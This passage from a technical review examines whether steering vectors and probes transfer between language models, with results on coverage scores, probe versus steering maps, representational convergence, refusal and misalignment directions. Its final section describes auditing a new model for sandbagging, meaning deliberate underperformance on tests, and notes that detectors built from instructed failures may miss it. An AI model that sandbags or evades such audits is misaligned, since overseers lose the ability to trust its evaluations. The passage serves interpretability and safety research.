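where $E$ is the result in the target, such as its accuracy on a test, and $E_0$ is the result without any direction. If a model answers 40% of questions correctly by itself, 70% with its native direction and 64% with a translated one, recovery is 24/30, or 80%. It is negative if the translated direction makes the result worse than no direction at all.

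A large enough push in almost any direction can change a model's behaviour, so a transferred direction has to be compared with random ones. Armstrong and colleagues cite a study by Syed (2026) that mapped a direction for misaligned behaviour across four model families. The mapped direction changed the target models' behaviour, but random directions changed it about as much. Armstrong and colleagues' own controls include random source directions sent through the same map, in case the map itself tends to produce directions with strong effects.

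### Early tests

In January 2025, *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* reported that simple linear maps could align vectors for concepts such as happiness and fairness between language models. Oozeer and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*. According to Armstrong and colleagues, they translated steering vectors between models of up to 3 billion parameters, including vectors that counter a backdoor (a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave). They trained each map on data from the task itself, which later results suggest was important.

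Chen and colleagues mapped activations between a smaller and a larger model in each of three families, Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2. They trained a map in each direction together, with a penalty when mapping an activation there and back did not return the original. To check the maps, they ran one model up to a middle layer, mapped its activations into the other model and ran that model's remaining layers. Going from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium gave a prediction error of 3.08, compared with 3.07 for the small model alone and 2.77 for the medium one. The larger model's later layers could therefore use nearly all the information from the smaller model, but without improving the predictions. The result was worse in Gemma 2, where going from the 2-billion to the 9-billion-parameter model gave an error of 3.28, higher than either model's own.

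With maps in both directions, they could also translate a whole sparse autoencoder. They mapped the larger model's activations down, ran them through the smaller model's autoencoder and mapped the output back up. This beat a random autoencoder but was clearly worse than one trained on the larger model, with the unexplained share of the variance rising from 0.21 to 0.42 in the Gemma pair. This is partly because the smaller model's activation space has fewer dimensions and can't hold everything the larger model represents. The translated autoencoder was more useful as a starting point for training. In Pythia, training from it took 30% to 50% less computation to explain about 90% of the variance than training from scratch.

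Single directions transferred with mixed results. On average over eight datasets, a probe trained on Pythia-70M classified activations mapped down from Pythia-160M about as accurately as a probe trained on the larger model. Chen and colleagues also transferred vectors that make Gemma respond in another language. These worked well for some languages and hardly at all for others, with better results for more common languages. They trained their maps on general internet text, which may have contained too little text in the rarer languages.

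Agarwal (2026) later tested more distant models in *Cross-Architecture Steering Transfer in Language Models*. According to Armstrong and colleagues, transfer succeeded for most concepts in models above roughly 1.7 billion parameters and was weaker in smaller ones. Pinto (2026) writes in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* that Agarwal summarised the effect of steering as a win rate at a chosen strength.

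A steering result at one strength may not hold at others. Pinto steered the same models in ordinary chats and as tool-using agents. In all five cases that allowed a full comparison, the effect was larger in chats at some strengths and larger in agents at others. Comparing translated and native vectors at a single strength has the same weakness, because it can't show whether one vector works better or merely needs less strength.

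### What the map has to cover

Armstrong and colleagues translated directions between all 110 ordered pairs of their 11 models and varied the texts used to fit the maps. They fitted the *general* map on 5,400 ordinary questions, 600 from each of nine domains that include law, programming and school arithmetic. They then added *task prompts*, which are texts of the kind the direction is applied to. These were questions followed by each of their possible answers for the correctness direction, and film reviews for the sentiment probe. The task prompts had no labels showing which answers were right or which reviews were positive.

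The table shows the average recovery for correctness and the average accuracy for sentiment. The targets' own sentiment probes averaged 89.5%.

| Texts used to fit the map | TruthfulQA | ARC | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 77% | 16% | 81.7% |
| Ordinary questions and task prompts | 98% | 88% | 89.6% |
| Task prompts only | 99% | 87% | 88.8% |
| Ordinary questions and similar prompts from other datasets | 82% | 73% | 88.6% |
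| School arithmetic only | 15% | −66% | 57.5% |
| Control: random source direction, ordinary questions | −3% | −149% | 47.5% |

When the map is built from suitable texts, translated directions do nearly as well as native ones, while random directions do not. The choice of texts matters far more than how closely related the models are. With task prompts, recovery on TruthfulQA was 99% within model families and 98% across them, and the difference in the models' sizes had almost no effect. Refusal directions, the only ones the study used for steering, followed the same pattern, even in target models below the size at which Agarwal found weaker transfer.

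Texts on the right subject are not enough. The 5,400 ordinary questions included 600 from ARC, yet the general map recovered only 16% of the ARC gain, with an uncertainty interval that includes zero. The correctness direction is applied to the activation at the end of a question followed by a possible answer, and the general texts had no answers. Answer options from two other sets of exam questions helped a lot, so the texts don't have to come from the test's own dataset.

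The gap between 77% recovery on TruthfulQA and 16% on ARC looks larger than it is, because recovery is measured from the model's own accuracy rather than from the 25% that guessing gives. On TruthfulQA, the targets averaged 38% on their own and 76% with their native directions. On ARC, they averaged 57% on their own and 79% with native directions. A direction that ranks answers at random thus loses about 32 points on ARC, one and a half times the native gain, which explains the control's −149%. Measured from 25%, the general map keeps roughly 83% of the native performance on TruthfulQA and 66% on ARC. A gap remains, but the translated ARC direction clearly contains useful information.

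The 88% average on ARC also hides a difference between source models. With task prompts in the map, every source with at least 2.6 billion parameters recovered at least 86% of the gain in every target. The two smaller sources recovered between −25% and 89%. Translation can't fix a direction that doesn't work in its own model, and correctness directions hardly helped those two models on ARC.

These results help explain why, in *Thinking in Different Spaces* (Armstrong, 2026), maps fitted on one domain predicted activations in another very badly, with an average $R^2$ of −3.83. An $R^2$ of 1 is a perfect prediction, 0 is no better than always predicting the domain's average activation, and a negative score is worse than that. In the newer study, maps for a single domain scored 0.48 on new texts from that domain and −1.94 on the other eight. One map fitted on all nine domains scored 0.47, almost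 the same as nine specialised maps. But when Armstrong and colleagues left one domain out of the fitting, the score on it fell to −0.62, so the variety in the other eight was not enough. A non-linear map improved the fit by only about 0.05, which suggests that the main problem was the lack of texts from the tested domain, not the maps being linear.

A translated direction can work well even if the map predicts activations poorly. Three-quarters of the way up the models, where the sentiment and correctness directions operate, the map for all nine domains explained only 38% of the variance in the target's activations. But the direction is a difference between averages over many texts, so errors that vary from text to text largely cancel. The map also only has to translate that one direction approximately correctly.

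### A score for coverage

Whether the map's texts cover a direction is something one can calculate from the source's activations. Take the axes along which the activations on those texts vary independently. Let $s_i$ be the strength of the data along axis $i$, meaning the sum of the squared deviations from the average, and let $a_i$ be the length of the direction along that axis. Ridge regression shrinks what passes through the map along axis $i$ by the factor $s_i/(s_i+\lambda)$. Armstrong and colleagues define the *coverage score* as the share of the direction's length that survives:

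$$c=\frac{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2\left(\frac{s_i}{s_i+\lambda}\right)^2}}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}} .$$

Suppose two axes have data strengths of 99 and 1, and the penalty is 1. A direction along the first axis keeps 99/(99 + 1) of its length and scores 0.99, while one along the second keeps 1/(1 + 1) and scores 0.5. A direction (1, 1), halfway between them, shrinks to (0.99, 0.5) before the map converts it to the target's coordinates. It scores 0.78, and the shrinkage turns it 18 degrees towards the axis with more data.

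This turning is the main problem, because rescaling the direction afterwards restores its length but not its angle. A direction exactly along the second axis only becomes shorter, but in practice rescaling doesn't fully repair it either, because the map is less reliable there. If both axes have equal noise, the noise relative to the signal is about ten times as large on the second axis as on the first, because the signal-to-noise ratio grows with the square root of the data strength.

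Armstrong and colleagues prove that coverage limits the error if the target's activations really are a linear function of the source's plus random noise. Averaged over the noise, the angle $\theta$ between the translated and native directions satisfies

$$\sin\theta\le\kappa\sqrt{1-c^2}.$$

The factor $\kappa$ is at least 1, and it is large if the true relation between the models compresses this direction much more than others. With $\kappa=1$, a score of 0.99 limits the angle to about 8 degrees. But the average score on ARC was 0.83 even with task prompts, and at that level the formula sets no limit once $\kappa$ exceeds 1.8. The theorem explains well why more suitable texts help, but it guarantees little about a typical translation.

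The coverage score tracked recovery in the experiments, with a rank correlation across all pairs and maps of 0.71 for ARC, 0.68 for TruthfulQA and 0.45 for sentiment. For these three directions, coverage averaged 0.30 to 0.32 with school arithmetic alone, 0.58 to 0.64 with ordinary questions, and 0.83 to 0.93 with task prompts. The more than 16,000 runs mentioned in the paper's abstract reuse the same 11 models, so they amount to far fewer independent tests.

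A coverage score also can't be converted into an expected recovery. With the general map, the scores for ARC and TruthfulQA were similar, at 0.58 and 0.64, but recovery was 16% and 77%. The score is also mostly a poor guide to which of several sources will work best with a given map, because it doesn't measure how well the two models correspond. To compare sources, Armstrong and colleagues suggest replacing the target's activation on an ordinary question with the one the map predicts, then measuring how much the target's next-token probabilities change. Pairs with smaller changes tended to transfer correctness better, with rank correlations of −0.64 for ARC and −0.53 for TruthfulQA. This check needs no labels either.

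### How many prompts are "a few"?

The abstract of the same paper ends with the claim that interpretability results can be reused "at the cost of a few unlabeled prompts". As a test of that claim, the next table shows the effect of adding task prompts to the general map. The sentiment column gives the difference in accuracy from the target's own probe.

| Questions or reviews added | TruthfulQA | ARC | Sentiment |
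|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 16% | −7.8 points |
| 10 | 90% | 43% | −4.1 points |
| 25 | 93% | 65% | −4.0 points |
| 50 | 95% | 77% | −1.7 points |
| 100 | 97% | 83% | −1.3 points |
| 200 questions or 256 reviews | 98% | 88% | +0.2 points |

Ten questions are enough for TruthfulQA, and a few dozen reviews are enough for sentiment. On ARC, ten questions recover less than half of the gain, and the average ranged from 14% to 65% depending on which ten the researchers drew. Recovering 80% of the gain takes between 50 and 100 questions. Each question comes with all its answer options, so ten questions mean about 40 texts. These prompts are added to the 5,400 ordinary questions. Task prompts alone worked about as well, but only with the full set of 200 questions per dataset or 256 reviews, so the experiments don't show that a few prompts could replace the ordinary questions.

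The unlabelled prompts may be easy to collect, but many are needed to replace a few labels. In a comparison over four of the five random draws, translating the ARC direction with 200 unlabelled questions worked about as well as building a native one from 25 labelled questions. With equal numbers of questions, native directions built from labels always did better on both correctness tests. For sentiment, translation had a clear advantage with ten reviews, as the translated probe was 9 points more accurate than a native probe built from ten labelled reviews. With 25 reviews, the native probe was slightly better.

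The experiments on sentiment and correctness are a good test of how translation works, but they don't show much practical benefit, because whether a review is positive or an answer is correct doesn't depend on the model. Someone who has the 50 labelled questions used to find the source model's direction can run them through the target model and build a native direction in minutes. Translation would save work if the original data were lost or secret, or if the labels described the model itself, such as whether it knows the answer to a question.

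### Why probes and steering directions need different maps

A steering direction and a probe are both vectors, but Sadeghi and Becker show that carrying them from a source model to a target model takes different formulas. A steering direction is a movement in activation space, so we need the corresponding movement in the target. A probe turns an activation into a score, so we need a vector that gives the target's activations the same scores as the probe gives the source's.

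Let $M$ be the linear part of the map from source to target and $N$ that of a separate map from target to source. If the source's activation moves by $\delta$, the predicted activation in the target moves by $M\delta$. This is the formula for steering. A probe $w$ gives the source's activation $h_A$ the score $w^\top h_A$. In the target we only have $h_B$, so we first estimate the source's activation as $Nh_B$, leaving out the constant offset. The score becomes

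$$w^\top Nh_B=(N^\top w)^\top h_B,$$

so the translated probe is $N^\top w$. The steering direction goes through the forward map, and the probe goes through the *transpose of the reverse map*. The formulas come from Chen and colleagues, but Sadeghi and Becker were able to compare them on the same models and concepts.

For example, suppose the source's activation is $(a,b)$ and the target's is $(10a,b)$, so the target stretches one axis tenfold. A steering direction (1, 1) should become (10, 1), which raises $a$ and $b$ by one unit each in the target as well. A probe (1, 1) computes $a+b$. To get the same score from $(10a,b)$, the translated probe has to be (0.1, 1). Applying the forward map to the probe would instead give (10, 1) and a score of $100a+b$, in which $b$ has little weight. The two formulas give the same result if the map only rotates the space, because a rotation doesn't stretch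 anything.

Sadeghi and Becker translated probe and steering vectors between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, for six ordered pairs. They fitted the maps on 12,800 neutral Wikipedia passages, none of them about truthfulness or sentiment. They used the direction that detected the concept best as the probe and the difference of means as the steering vector. They compared translated and native steering vectors at the same level of side effect on unrelated text. The table shows the share of native performance that each translated vector kept, counting only performance above chance for probes.

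| Source → target | Truthfulness: probe | Truthfulness: steering | Sentiment: probe | Sentiment: steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Qwen | 81% | 64% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama → Gemma | 89% | 44% | 86% | 72% |
| Qwen → Llama | 83% | 54% | 91% | 65% |
| Qwen → Gemma | 88% | 53% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma → Llama | 91% | 62% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma → Qwen | 89% | 69% | 91% | 81% |

Probes kept 81% to 91% of their performance, while steering directions kept 44% to 93% and did worse than the probe in 11 of the 12 cases. The choice of formula had a large effect. Probes transferred to Gemma with the forward map kept −10% to 17% of their performance, compared with 86% to 91% with the correct formula. Steering directions also did better with their own formula in all 12 cases.

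The comparison between probing and steering is less firm than the count of 11 out of 12 suggests. Before running the experiments, Sadeghi and Becker decided that keeping at least 80% would count as strong sharing and less than 50% as weak. By these thresholds, one case shows strong sharing for the probe only, two show it for both, and nine are inconclusive, mostly because steering fell between the two. The 12 cases also come from only three models, so any peculiarity of Gemma would affect eight of them.

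The two percentages don't measure quite the same thing either. The native probes scored nearly perfectly, and near the top of the scale a probe can get noticeably worse at separating the classes while its score barely drops. When Sadeghi and Becker converted the scores to the distance between the classes in units of their spread, the translated probes kept only 65% to 79% of the native probes' distance. They still did better than steering in nine cases, including all six for truthfulness, so there is probably a difference, but it is smaller than it appears in the table.

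The maps may also cause part of the steering loss. They explained 48% to 70% of the variance on neutral text but only 13% to 47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. The general map in the experiments by Armstrong and colleagues had a similar problem, and fitting it on suitable texts removed most of the loss. A next test would be to add unlabelled reviews and answers to the data used to fit these maps and see whether steering then carries over as well as probing does.

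Armstrong and colleagues sent their sentiment and correctness directions forward through the map and then used them for reading. This was reasonable, despite the toy example's warning, because those directions are plain differences of means. The forward map turns a difference of means in the source into an estimate of the difference of means in the target, which works well for reading wherever the target's own does. Sadeghi and Becker found that a difference of means translated this way read about as well as the target's native one. In their Gemma model, the native one was almost useless as a probe, so the translated one was too.

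The Gemma results also suggest that a translated direction shouldn't be judged by its angle to the native direction. Sentiment directions translated from Llama and Qwen had cosine similarities of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own difference of means, no better than directions built from shuffled labels, but they steered Gemma 72% and 70% as strongly as the native direction. Sadeghi and Becker think this is because most of Gemma's difference of means lies along directions unrelated to sentiment, which the translated vectors avoid.

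They also tested a concept whose labels do depend on the model, namely whether it can answer a given trivia question. Building each native direction took six answers from the model to each of 4,000 questions. Probes translated from another model kept 89% to 96% of the native performance above chance. Translated steering directions were again less reliable, with 30% to 79% of the native effect on how often the model declined to answer questions it was unsure about. Translation could save real work for concepts like this, but the researchers could calculate these percentages only because they had already built the native directions.

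## Does successful translation show that models share mechanisms?

Armstrong and colleagues translated refusal directions between models. When they fitted the map on ordinary questions, the translated directions had on average 54% of the native direction's effect. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless instructions to the map's texts raised this to 102%, while random directions of the same size had at most 1%. Translating refusal saves no labelling, but they see it as evidence that the mechanism of refusal corresponds across models.

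Their reasoning depends on the map being simple. A linear map can rotate, stretch and mix coordinates, but it can't compute which requests are harmful, and it is fitted without labels for harmfulness. If a refusal direction from one model still makes the target model refuse after mapping, and random directions don't, the two models probably place refusal in a similar position relative to everything else they represent.

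The strength of this argument depends on which texts were used to fit the map. A map fitted on harmful and harmless instructions can simply match the gap between the two groups in one model to the gap in the other. That would work even if the models had nothing else in common, as long as each separates the groups in a consistent direction. The 54% is therefore better evidence of a shared organisation than the 102%, because it comes from a map that was fitted on ordinary questions and had to translate refusal without any examples of it.

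### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

One explanation for such results is the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed in 2024. They argue that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow, even if some learn from text and others from images. The name refers to Plato's prisoners in a cave, who infer the objects outside from their shadows. The hypothesis is about which inputs a model treats as similar, so it is a different claim from universality, which is about the features and circuits inside the model.

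Researchers often test it with *centred kernel alignment* (CKA). Run $n$ texts through both models, subtract each model's average activation, and write the results as the rows of two matrices, $X$ and $Y$. Then

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The same number comes from making a table for each model of how similar every text is to every other (the entries of $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$) and taking the cosine similarity of the two tables. Rotating a model's activations or multiplying them all by the same number leaves the score unchanged, and the models can have different widths.

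For example, suppose model A has one coordinate and places three texts at −1, 0 and 1. If model B places them at (0, −3), (0, 0) and (0, 3), CKA is 1, because B's layout is A's layout rotated and enlarged. If model C places them at −1, 2 and −1, CKA is 0. The first and third texts are furthest apart in A but in the same place in C.

CKA can also be high for two unrelated models if their activations have many more coordinates than there are texts. In that case, even random activations are nearly at right angles to one another, so each text resembles only itself and the two models produce almost the same similarity table. Researchers can check for this by shuffling the texts in one model and computing the score again.

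*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) cites a critique by Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) that makes such a correction. They found that models' width and depth inflate similarity scores, and that only agreement about local neighbourhoods remains after calibration. If so, models agree on which few texts are closest to a given one, without sharing an overall layout.

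Agreement between models seems to be more than local, at least in the 11 models that Armstrong and colleagues tested. If it were only local, we might expect each region of activation space to need its own map, but maps fitted on small neighbourhoods predicted activations no better than one map for the whole space. Halfway through their layers, the models also had an average CKA of 0.84, against 0.01 with shuffled texts. Armstrong and colleagues still prefer to describe convergence as agreement within the regions a map was fitted on, because maps work so poorly outside them. But that failure is also compatible with a shared global layout, since the maps had no data there.

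### Models that share no training text

Language models usually learn from overlapping collections of web pages, which could explain much of their similarity. Zhou and colleagues avoided this overlap by comparing nine small transformers from the Goldfish family, each trained on only one language. They ran translations of the same sentences through each of the 36 pairs of models. The average CKA in the last layer was 0.78 when the sentences matched and 0.17 when they were shuffled. It was highest for related languages, such as English and German (0.82), and lowest for distant ones, such as Chinese and Arabic (0.64). The scores also rose with the amount of training text.

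They then fitted a single rotation on translated sentences and used it to carry whole activations between models. When they inserted a rotated activation from the English model into the German one during a factual completion, the German model usually switched to the English model's answer. More flexible maps reproduced the activations more accurately but were worse at matching sentences with their translations.

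This is good evidence for the hypothesis, because the correspondence can't come from shared documents. The Goldfish models do share an architecture, but Zhou and colleagues found the same alignment among five models of about 1 billion parameters from different research groups. But the inserted activation contained the English model's answer, so the experiment shows that the German model can use a result computed elsewhere, not that it looks up capitals in the same way.

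### Which layers are alike?

*Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) compared four transformers and the recurrent network Mamba, all with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. It measured how far apart each model places every pair of short texts, then correlated these distances between models. The average correlation was 0.64 to 0.65 at the final layer and 0.33 to 0.45 in the middle layers, all far above chance.

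They also fitted one rotation per model to map its representations into a space shared by all five. At the final layer, a new text's representation from one model was closest to the same text's representation from another in 91% to 93% of cases, compared with 3% by chance. In the middle layers, this fell to between 26% and 40%, while separate linear maps for each pair of models reached 56% to 67%. The middle layers of these models therefore do correspond, but rotations don't fully capture the correspondence.

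Usama and Chang found nearly the opposite pattern in *Convergence Without Understanding*. They split each of 14 models at the layer where a probe could first predict whether the model would answer a question correctly. Average CKA was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. They conclude that models process questions similarly at first but then reason about them differently, so findings about early processing should carry over to new models, but findings about reasoning circuits mostly should not.

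The two studies measured different things, which may explain the disagreement. Gabriel and colleagues averaged the activations over all tokens of a text, while Usama and Chang used only the last token. Two dimensions accounted for at least 98% of the variance in the middle layers of the four transformers that Gabriel and colleagues tested, so the distances in those layers may reflect very little of what the models represent.

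A low CKA also doesn't mean that translation will fail. The score falls when one model stretches some axes more than another does, but a linear map can undo the stretching. A high score doesn't have to come from learning. Usama and Chang found that untrained networks had an average CKA of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. A measure based on nearest neighbours also rated the untrained networks as more similar.

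### From similar activations to similar effects

Two models could represent texts similarly but use those representations differently. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) therefore compares how activations affect the models' outputs. It uses the *Jacobian lens*, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced in July 2026 and first applied to Anthropic's Claude models.

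A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. Here it contains how much each coordinate of the model's final activation changes when we change each coordinate at layer $\ell$ slightly. The lens adds up the effects on the current and later tokens and averages over many texts to get one matrix, $J_\ell$. The model scores each possible next word $t$ by comparing its final activation with an output vector $u_t$. A small push $\delta$ at layer $\ell$ therefore changes the word's score by about $u_t^\top J_\ell\,\delta$, up to a scaling factor. This is the same as $v_t^\top\delta$, where

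$$v_t=J_\ell^\top u_t .$$

Among pushes of a given size, one along $v_t$ raises the word's score the most. For example, if

$$J_\ell=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

and $u_t=(1,1)$, then $v_t=(3,1)$, so a push along the first axis raises the score three times as much as an equal push along the second. The logit lens is the special case in which the later layers pass the activation on unchanged.

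Murphy and Brostow computed these vectors for 1,456 English words in 23 models from five families, with 160 million to 32 billion parameters. For each model they made a matrix of the cosine similarities between words, then compared the matrices using a version of CKA corrected for small-sample bias. The next table shows averages over pairs of models from different families.

| Word vectors compared | CKA |
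|---|---|
| Output vectors alone | 0.64 |
| Jacobian lens, first layer | 0.50 |
| Jacobian lens, late layers | 0.78 |
| The same, with words shuffled | 0.002 |
| The same, after removing statistics on which words occur together | 0.72 |
| The same, with random layers below a trained output (ten models) | 0.57 |

Much of the agreement is already in the output vectors, as expected, since models learn similar facts about which words are interchangeable. But the trained layers add to it, and common word statistics explain only a small part. Murphy and Brostow also found that agreement about each word's ten nearest neighbours rose with depth, so their result doesn't depend only on the kind of global score that Gröger and his co-authors criticise.

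They then tested whether a rotation could carry word vectors between models. This is a stricter test than allowing any linear map, because a rotation keeps all angles and relative lengths. Those angles are meaningful within a model that uses RMSNorm, because stretching its residual stream would change what the model computes, while rotating it would not. They fitted the rotation on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others that shared no word stem with them.

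In late layers, pushing along the rotated vector made the intended word the most likely one at least 97% of the time. Murphy and Brostow also measured the side effects, since a push towards one word slightly changes the probability of every other word. A push towards "dog", for example, should raise "puppy" more than "carburetor". The side effects of the rotated vector had a rank correlation of 0.72 with those of the target's own vector, compared with 0.78 for the best linear map. The often-quoted 92% is the ratio of these two correlations, so it measures how close a rotation comes to the best linear map, not how much of the native effect carries over.

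The 0.72 compares two pushes in the same model, so it shows that the rotation finds roughly the right direction in the target, but not that source and target react alike. When Murphy and Brostow pushed two models towards the same word, each with its own vector, the side effects correlated at only about 0.45. With vectors taken from average activations instead, the correlation was 0.62 to 0.68. Both results are well above chance, but the later layers could still work quite differently.

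Single words are also an easy case for translation. Murphy and Brostow fitted a rotation to the activations of words and used it to transfer vectors for seven character traits between four instruction-tuned models. The transferred vectors moved the target model's behaviour in the right direction, with an average of 57% of the effect of the target's own vectors (uncertainty interval 38% to 78%).

Ognev and colleagues made a related check on their shared dictionary for four models. For 88 of 90 shared features, descriptions based on each model's own activity gave the same concept in all four. They also steered the models with 12 of the features, using each model's own version of the direction. As the steering strength increased, the three models of equal width responded almost identically. The dictionary's training rewards agreement on what the features represent, but not on the effects of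 steering with them.

### Vision models as a test case

Vision models show more clearly that similar activations and similar effects can occur without each other. Murphy and Brostow rotated the difference between the vectors for "elephant" and "dog" from a text-only Llama model into Qwen3-VL, which reads images as well as text. When they added it to the part of the model that processes a photo of a dog, Qwen3-VL identified the dog as an elephant. Across many pairs of objects and four source models, this worked 87% of the time.

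Qwen3-VL could have learned the correspondence from its training data, which paired images with text. Murphy and Brostow therefore repeated the test with image classifiers trained on images labeled only with category numbers, not words. Rotated vectors increased the classifier's output for the intended category in all 437 pairs of a language model and a classifier, but their effect was only 23% as large as that of the classifier's own vectors.

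The correspondence was missing in vision models from the DINO family, which learn from unlabelled images. Their activations resembled those of language models. But when Murphy and Brostow attached a simple classifier and computed Jacobian-lens vectors, these matched the language models' vectors less well than vectors from copies of the vision models with random layers did. Murphy and Brostow suggest that effects align only when a model has been trained all the way through to an output that stands for concepts. Language models have such an output, so the failure may not apply to them, but it shows that similar activations don't always have similar effects.

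### Effects that random directions also have

*Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026) shows how a translation can appear to have succeeded when it hasn't. Syed trained four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters to write insecure code, after which they often put code into answers where it didn't belong. He computed a direction for this behaviour by subtracting the average activation before the training from the average after it. Subtracting this direction at the final layer cut the number of such answers in the Qwen model from 70 to 32 out of 115.

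Syed then translated the directions between all 12 ordered pairs of models. Six of the translated directions reduced the number of answers with unwanted code, by 13 to 46. Gemma's direction left Qwen with 27 such answers, fewer than Qwen's own direction did. Syed rejected a direction as non-specific if a random direction of the same size achieved at least half of its reduction, and all six translated directions failed this test. The models' own directions passed it in three of the four models, and the result for Gemma depended on the random seed.

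The size of the translated directions is a likely cause. Random directions matched in size to Llama's native direction changed at most two answers, while random directions matched to the translated ones had large effects at the same layer of the same model. The translated directions were therefore probably much larger, and directions that large may suppress code simply by disrupting the model. Syed also fitted his maps on only 115 prompts. Armstrong and colleagues rescaled every direction to suit the target and used more suitable texts, and their random directions had almost no effect.

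Syed's result therefore doesn't show that directions for misaligned behaviour can't be translated, only that these translations are no evidence of a shared direction.

A translated direction can also be readable without being useful for steering. In his data, Llama's direction separated misaligned from normal activations in the other three models with 75% to 93% accuracy (the highest figure is very uncertain), but subtracting it didn't reduce the unwanted code in any of them. The same can happen within one model. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) describes a direction for how authoritative a source in the prompt is. It carried over almost perfectly between facts about states and facts about countries when used for reading, but steering with it had a negligible effect on the model's choices.

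Usama and Chang claim more broadly that information shared between models has little influence on their answers. They trained a probe to predict from one model's activations whether that model would get a question right, then applied it to other models, where it was correct 66% of the time. When they removed the part of the activations that such probes rely on, only 1.5% of answers changed, or 5.5% in a larger sample of questions.

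This is weaker evidence against shared mechanisms than it sounds. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been correct 62.9% of the time, so the probe found little shared information. A model also has no obvious need for information about whether its answer will be right when choosing that answer, so removing this information might change little even if two models handled it identically.

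The probe may have detected the type of question rather than whether the model would answer it correctly. Gabriel and colleagues at first thought that a question's position in their common space predicted whether Pythia would answer it correctly. Then they noticed that Pythia had failed all 24 arithmetic questions and answered 21 of 24 factual ones correctly, so the position could predict correctness just by revealing the type of question. Usama and Chang's questions came from four quite different subjects, so the probe could have relied on subject in the same way.

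### How steering bypasses the circuit

Even a translation that passes every control leaves out part of the mechanism. Write an activation as

$$h=g+c\,r,$$

where $r$ is the refusal direction, $c$ is how far the activation lies along it, and $g$ is everything else. Earlier layers read the request and set $c$, and later layers respond to it. Steering adds a fixed amount to $c$ directly, so its effect depends only on the later layers and on the activation they receive. Two models could compute $c$ in completely different ways and still respond identically to steering.

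Suppose model A sets $c$ high whenever a request mentions a weapon, and model B sets it high whenever a request asks for help hurting someone. If the texts used to fit the map include only requests on which these rules agree, a linear map can send A's refusal direction to B's, and the translated direction will work in B. But A will refuse to write a history of gunpowder, while B will write it. Someone who used A's circuit to predict which requests B refuses would therefore get some of them wrong, even though the translation had passed its tests.

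Steering tests the later layers, but a refusal rate is a coarse measure of what they do. Side effects are a finer measure, and Murphy and Brostow found only moderate agreement on them. The Jacobian lens also can't identify which components are responsible, because it combines everything the later layers do into one matrix.

Checking whether the models share a circuit would take a different experiment. Researchers would have to find the components that write to the direction in the source model, look for components in the target model that write to the translated direction on the same texts, and disable both sets to see whether refusal fails on the same requests. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested circuits. Sun and Toneva's results are a reason for caution, because GPT-2 and Pythia seem to use different circuits for the same task.

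The refusal results therefore support a narrower claim than Armstrong and colleagues make. Their models have corresponding refusal directions, and pushing along these directions has a similar effect on how often the models refuse. The results don't show how each model decides that a request is harmful.

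## Which kind of transfer does an audit of a new frontier model need?

An alignment audit looks for hidden or unintended behaviour in a model. This is harder than finding a refusal direction, where researchers can produce as many examples of refusal as they like. An auditor may be looking for something the model does rarely, or only when it doesn't seem to be under test, and may not have a single confirmed example of it.

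Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a new model *sandbags*, meaning it deliberately underperforms on tests of its abilities. Researchers have already studied sandbagging in a few older models. The audit has five steps, and each relies on that earlier work in a different way.

| Step | In this audit | What has to carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Choose what to look for | Put sandbagging on the list | Findings about how earlier models misbehaved |
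| Build the tool | Subtract the average activation on sincere answers from the average on deliberately bad ones | A method, and the general finding that models represent such things in a form it can detect |
| Check the tool on this model | Tell the model to fail some questions on purpose, and see whether the tool picks them out | The method |
| Read the result | Score the model's answers on the real tests | The method, with earlier findings as a guide to what a score means |
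| Conclude | Report that the model sandbags, or that it doesn't | Little for a positive result; for a negative one, a finding about how models represent sandbagging |

A mistaken finding does limited harm at the first step. If sandbagging in older models has no counterpart in the new one, the auditor wastes some time. Leaving out a behaviour that only the new model has is worse, and findings about older models don't prevent that. To build and check the tool, the auditor mostly needs a method that works after retuning. The auditor also has to set the threshold for a suspicious score using the new model's own activations.

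Positive and negative results then need different support. Suppose the tool marks some of the model's test answers as deliberately bad. The auditor can remove the direction and see whether the test scores improve, or ask the same questions in a setting that doesn't look like a test. These checks take place in the new model, so they don't depend on how reliable the tool was on other models. Even a tool that is usually wrong can be useful if one of the cases it marks is real.

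If the tool marks nothing, the auditor has nothing to follow up. The model may not sandbag, or it may sandbag in a way the tool can't detect. The auditor built the tool from answers that were bad *on instruction*, and a model that underperforms without instructions may represent its underperformance differently. To rule that out, the auditor would need a finding about how this model, which nobody has studied yet, would represent sandbagging.

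### How much a clean result is worth

Let $p$ be the probability, before the audit, that the model has a hidden behaviour. Let $s$ be the share of real cases that the tool catches, and $f$ the share of harmless models on which it raises a false alarm. If the tool finds nothing, the probability that the behaviour is there anyway is

$$\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s)+(1-p)(1-f)} .$$

Suppose 100 of 1,000 new models have a hidden behaviour. The tool raises false alarms on 5% of the other 900, so it correctly clears 855. If it catches 90 of the 100 models with the behaviour, it wrongly clears the remaining 10. So 10 of the 865 models it clears, or about 1%, have the behaviour. The table gives the same calculation for weaker tools.

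| Share of real cases the tool catches | Probability of the behaviour after a clean result | Probability after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2% | 67% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 53% |
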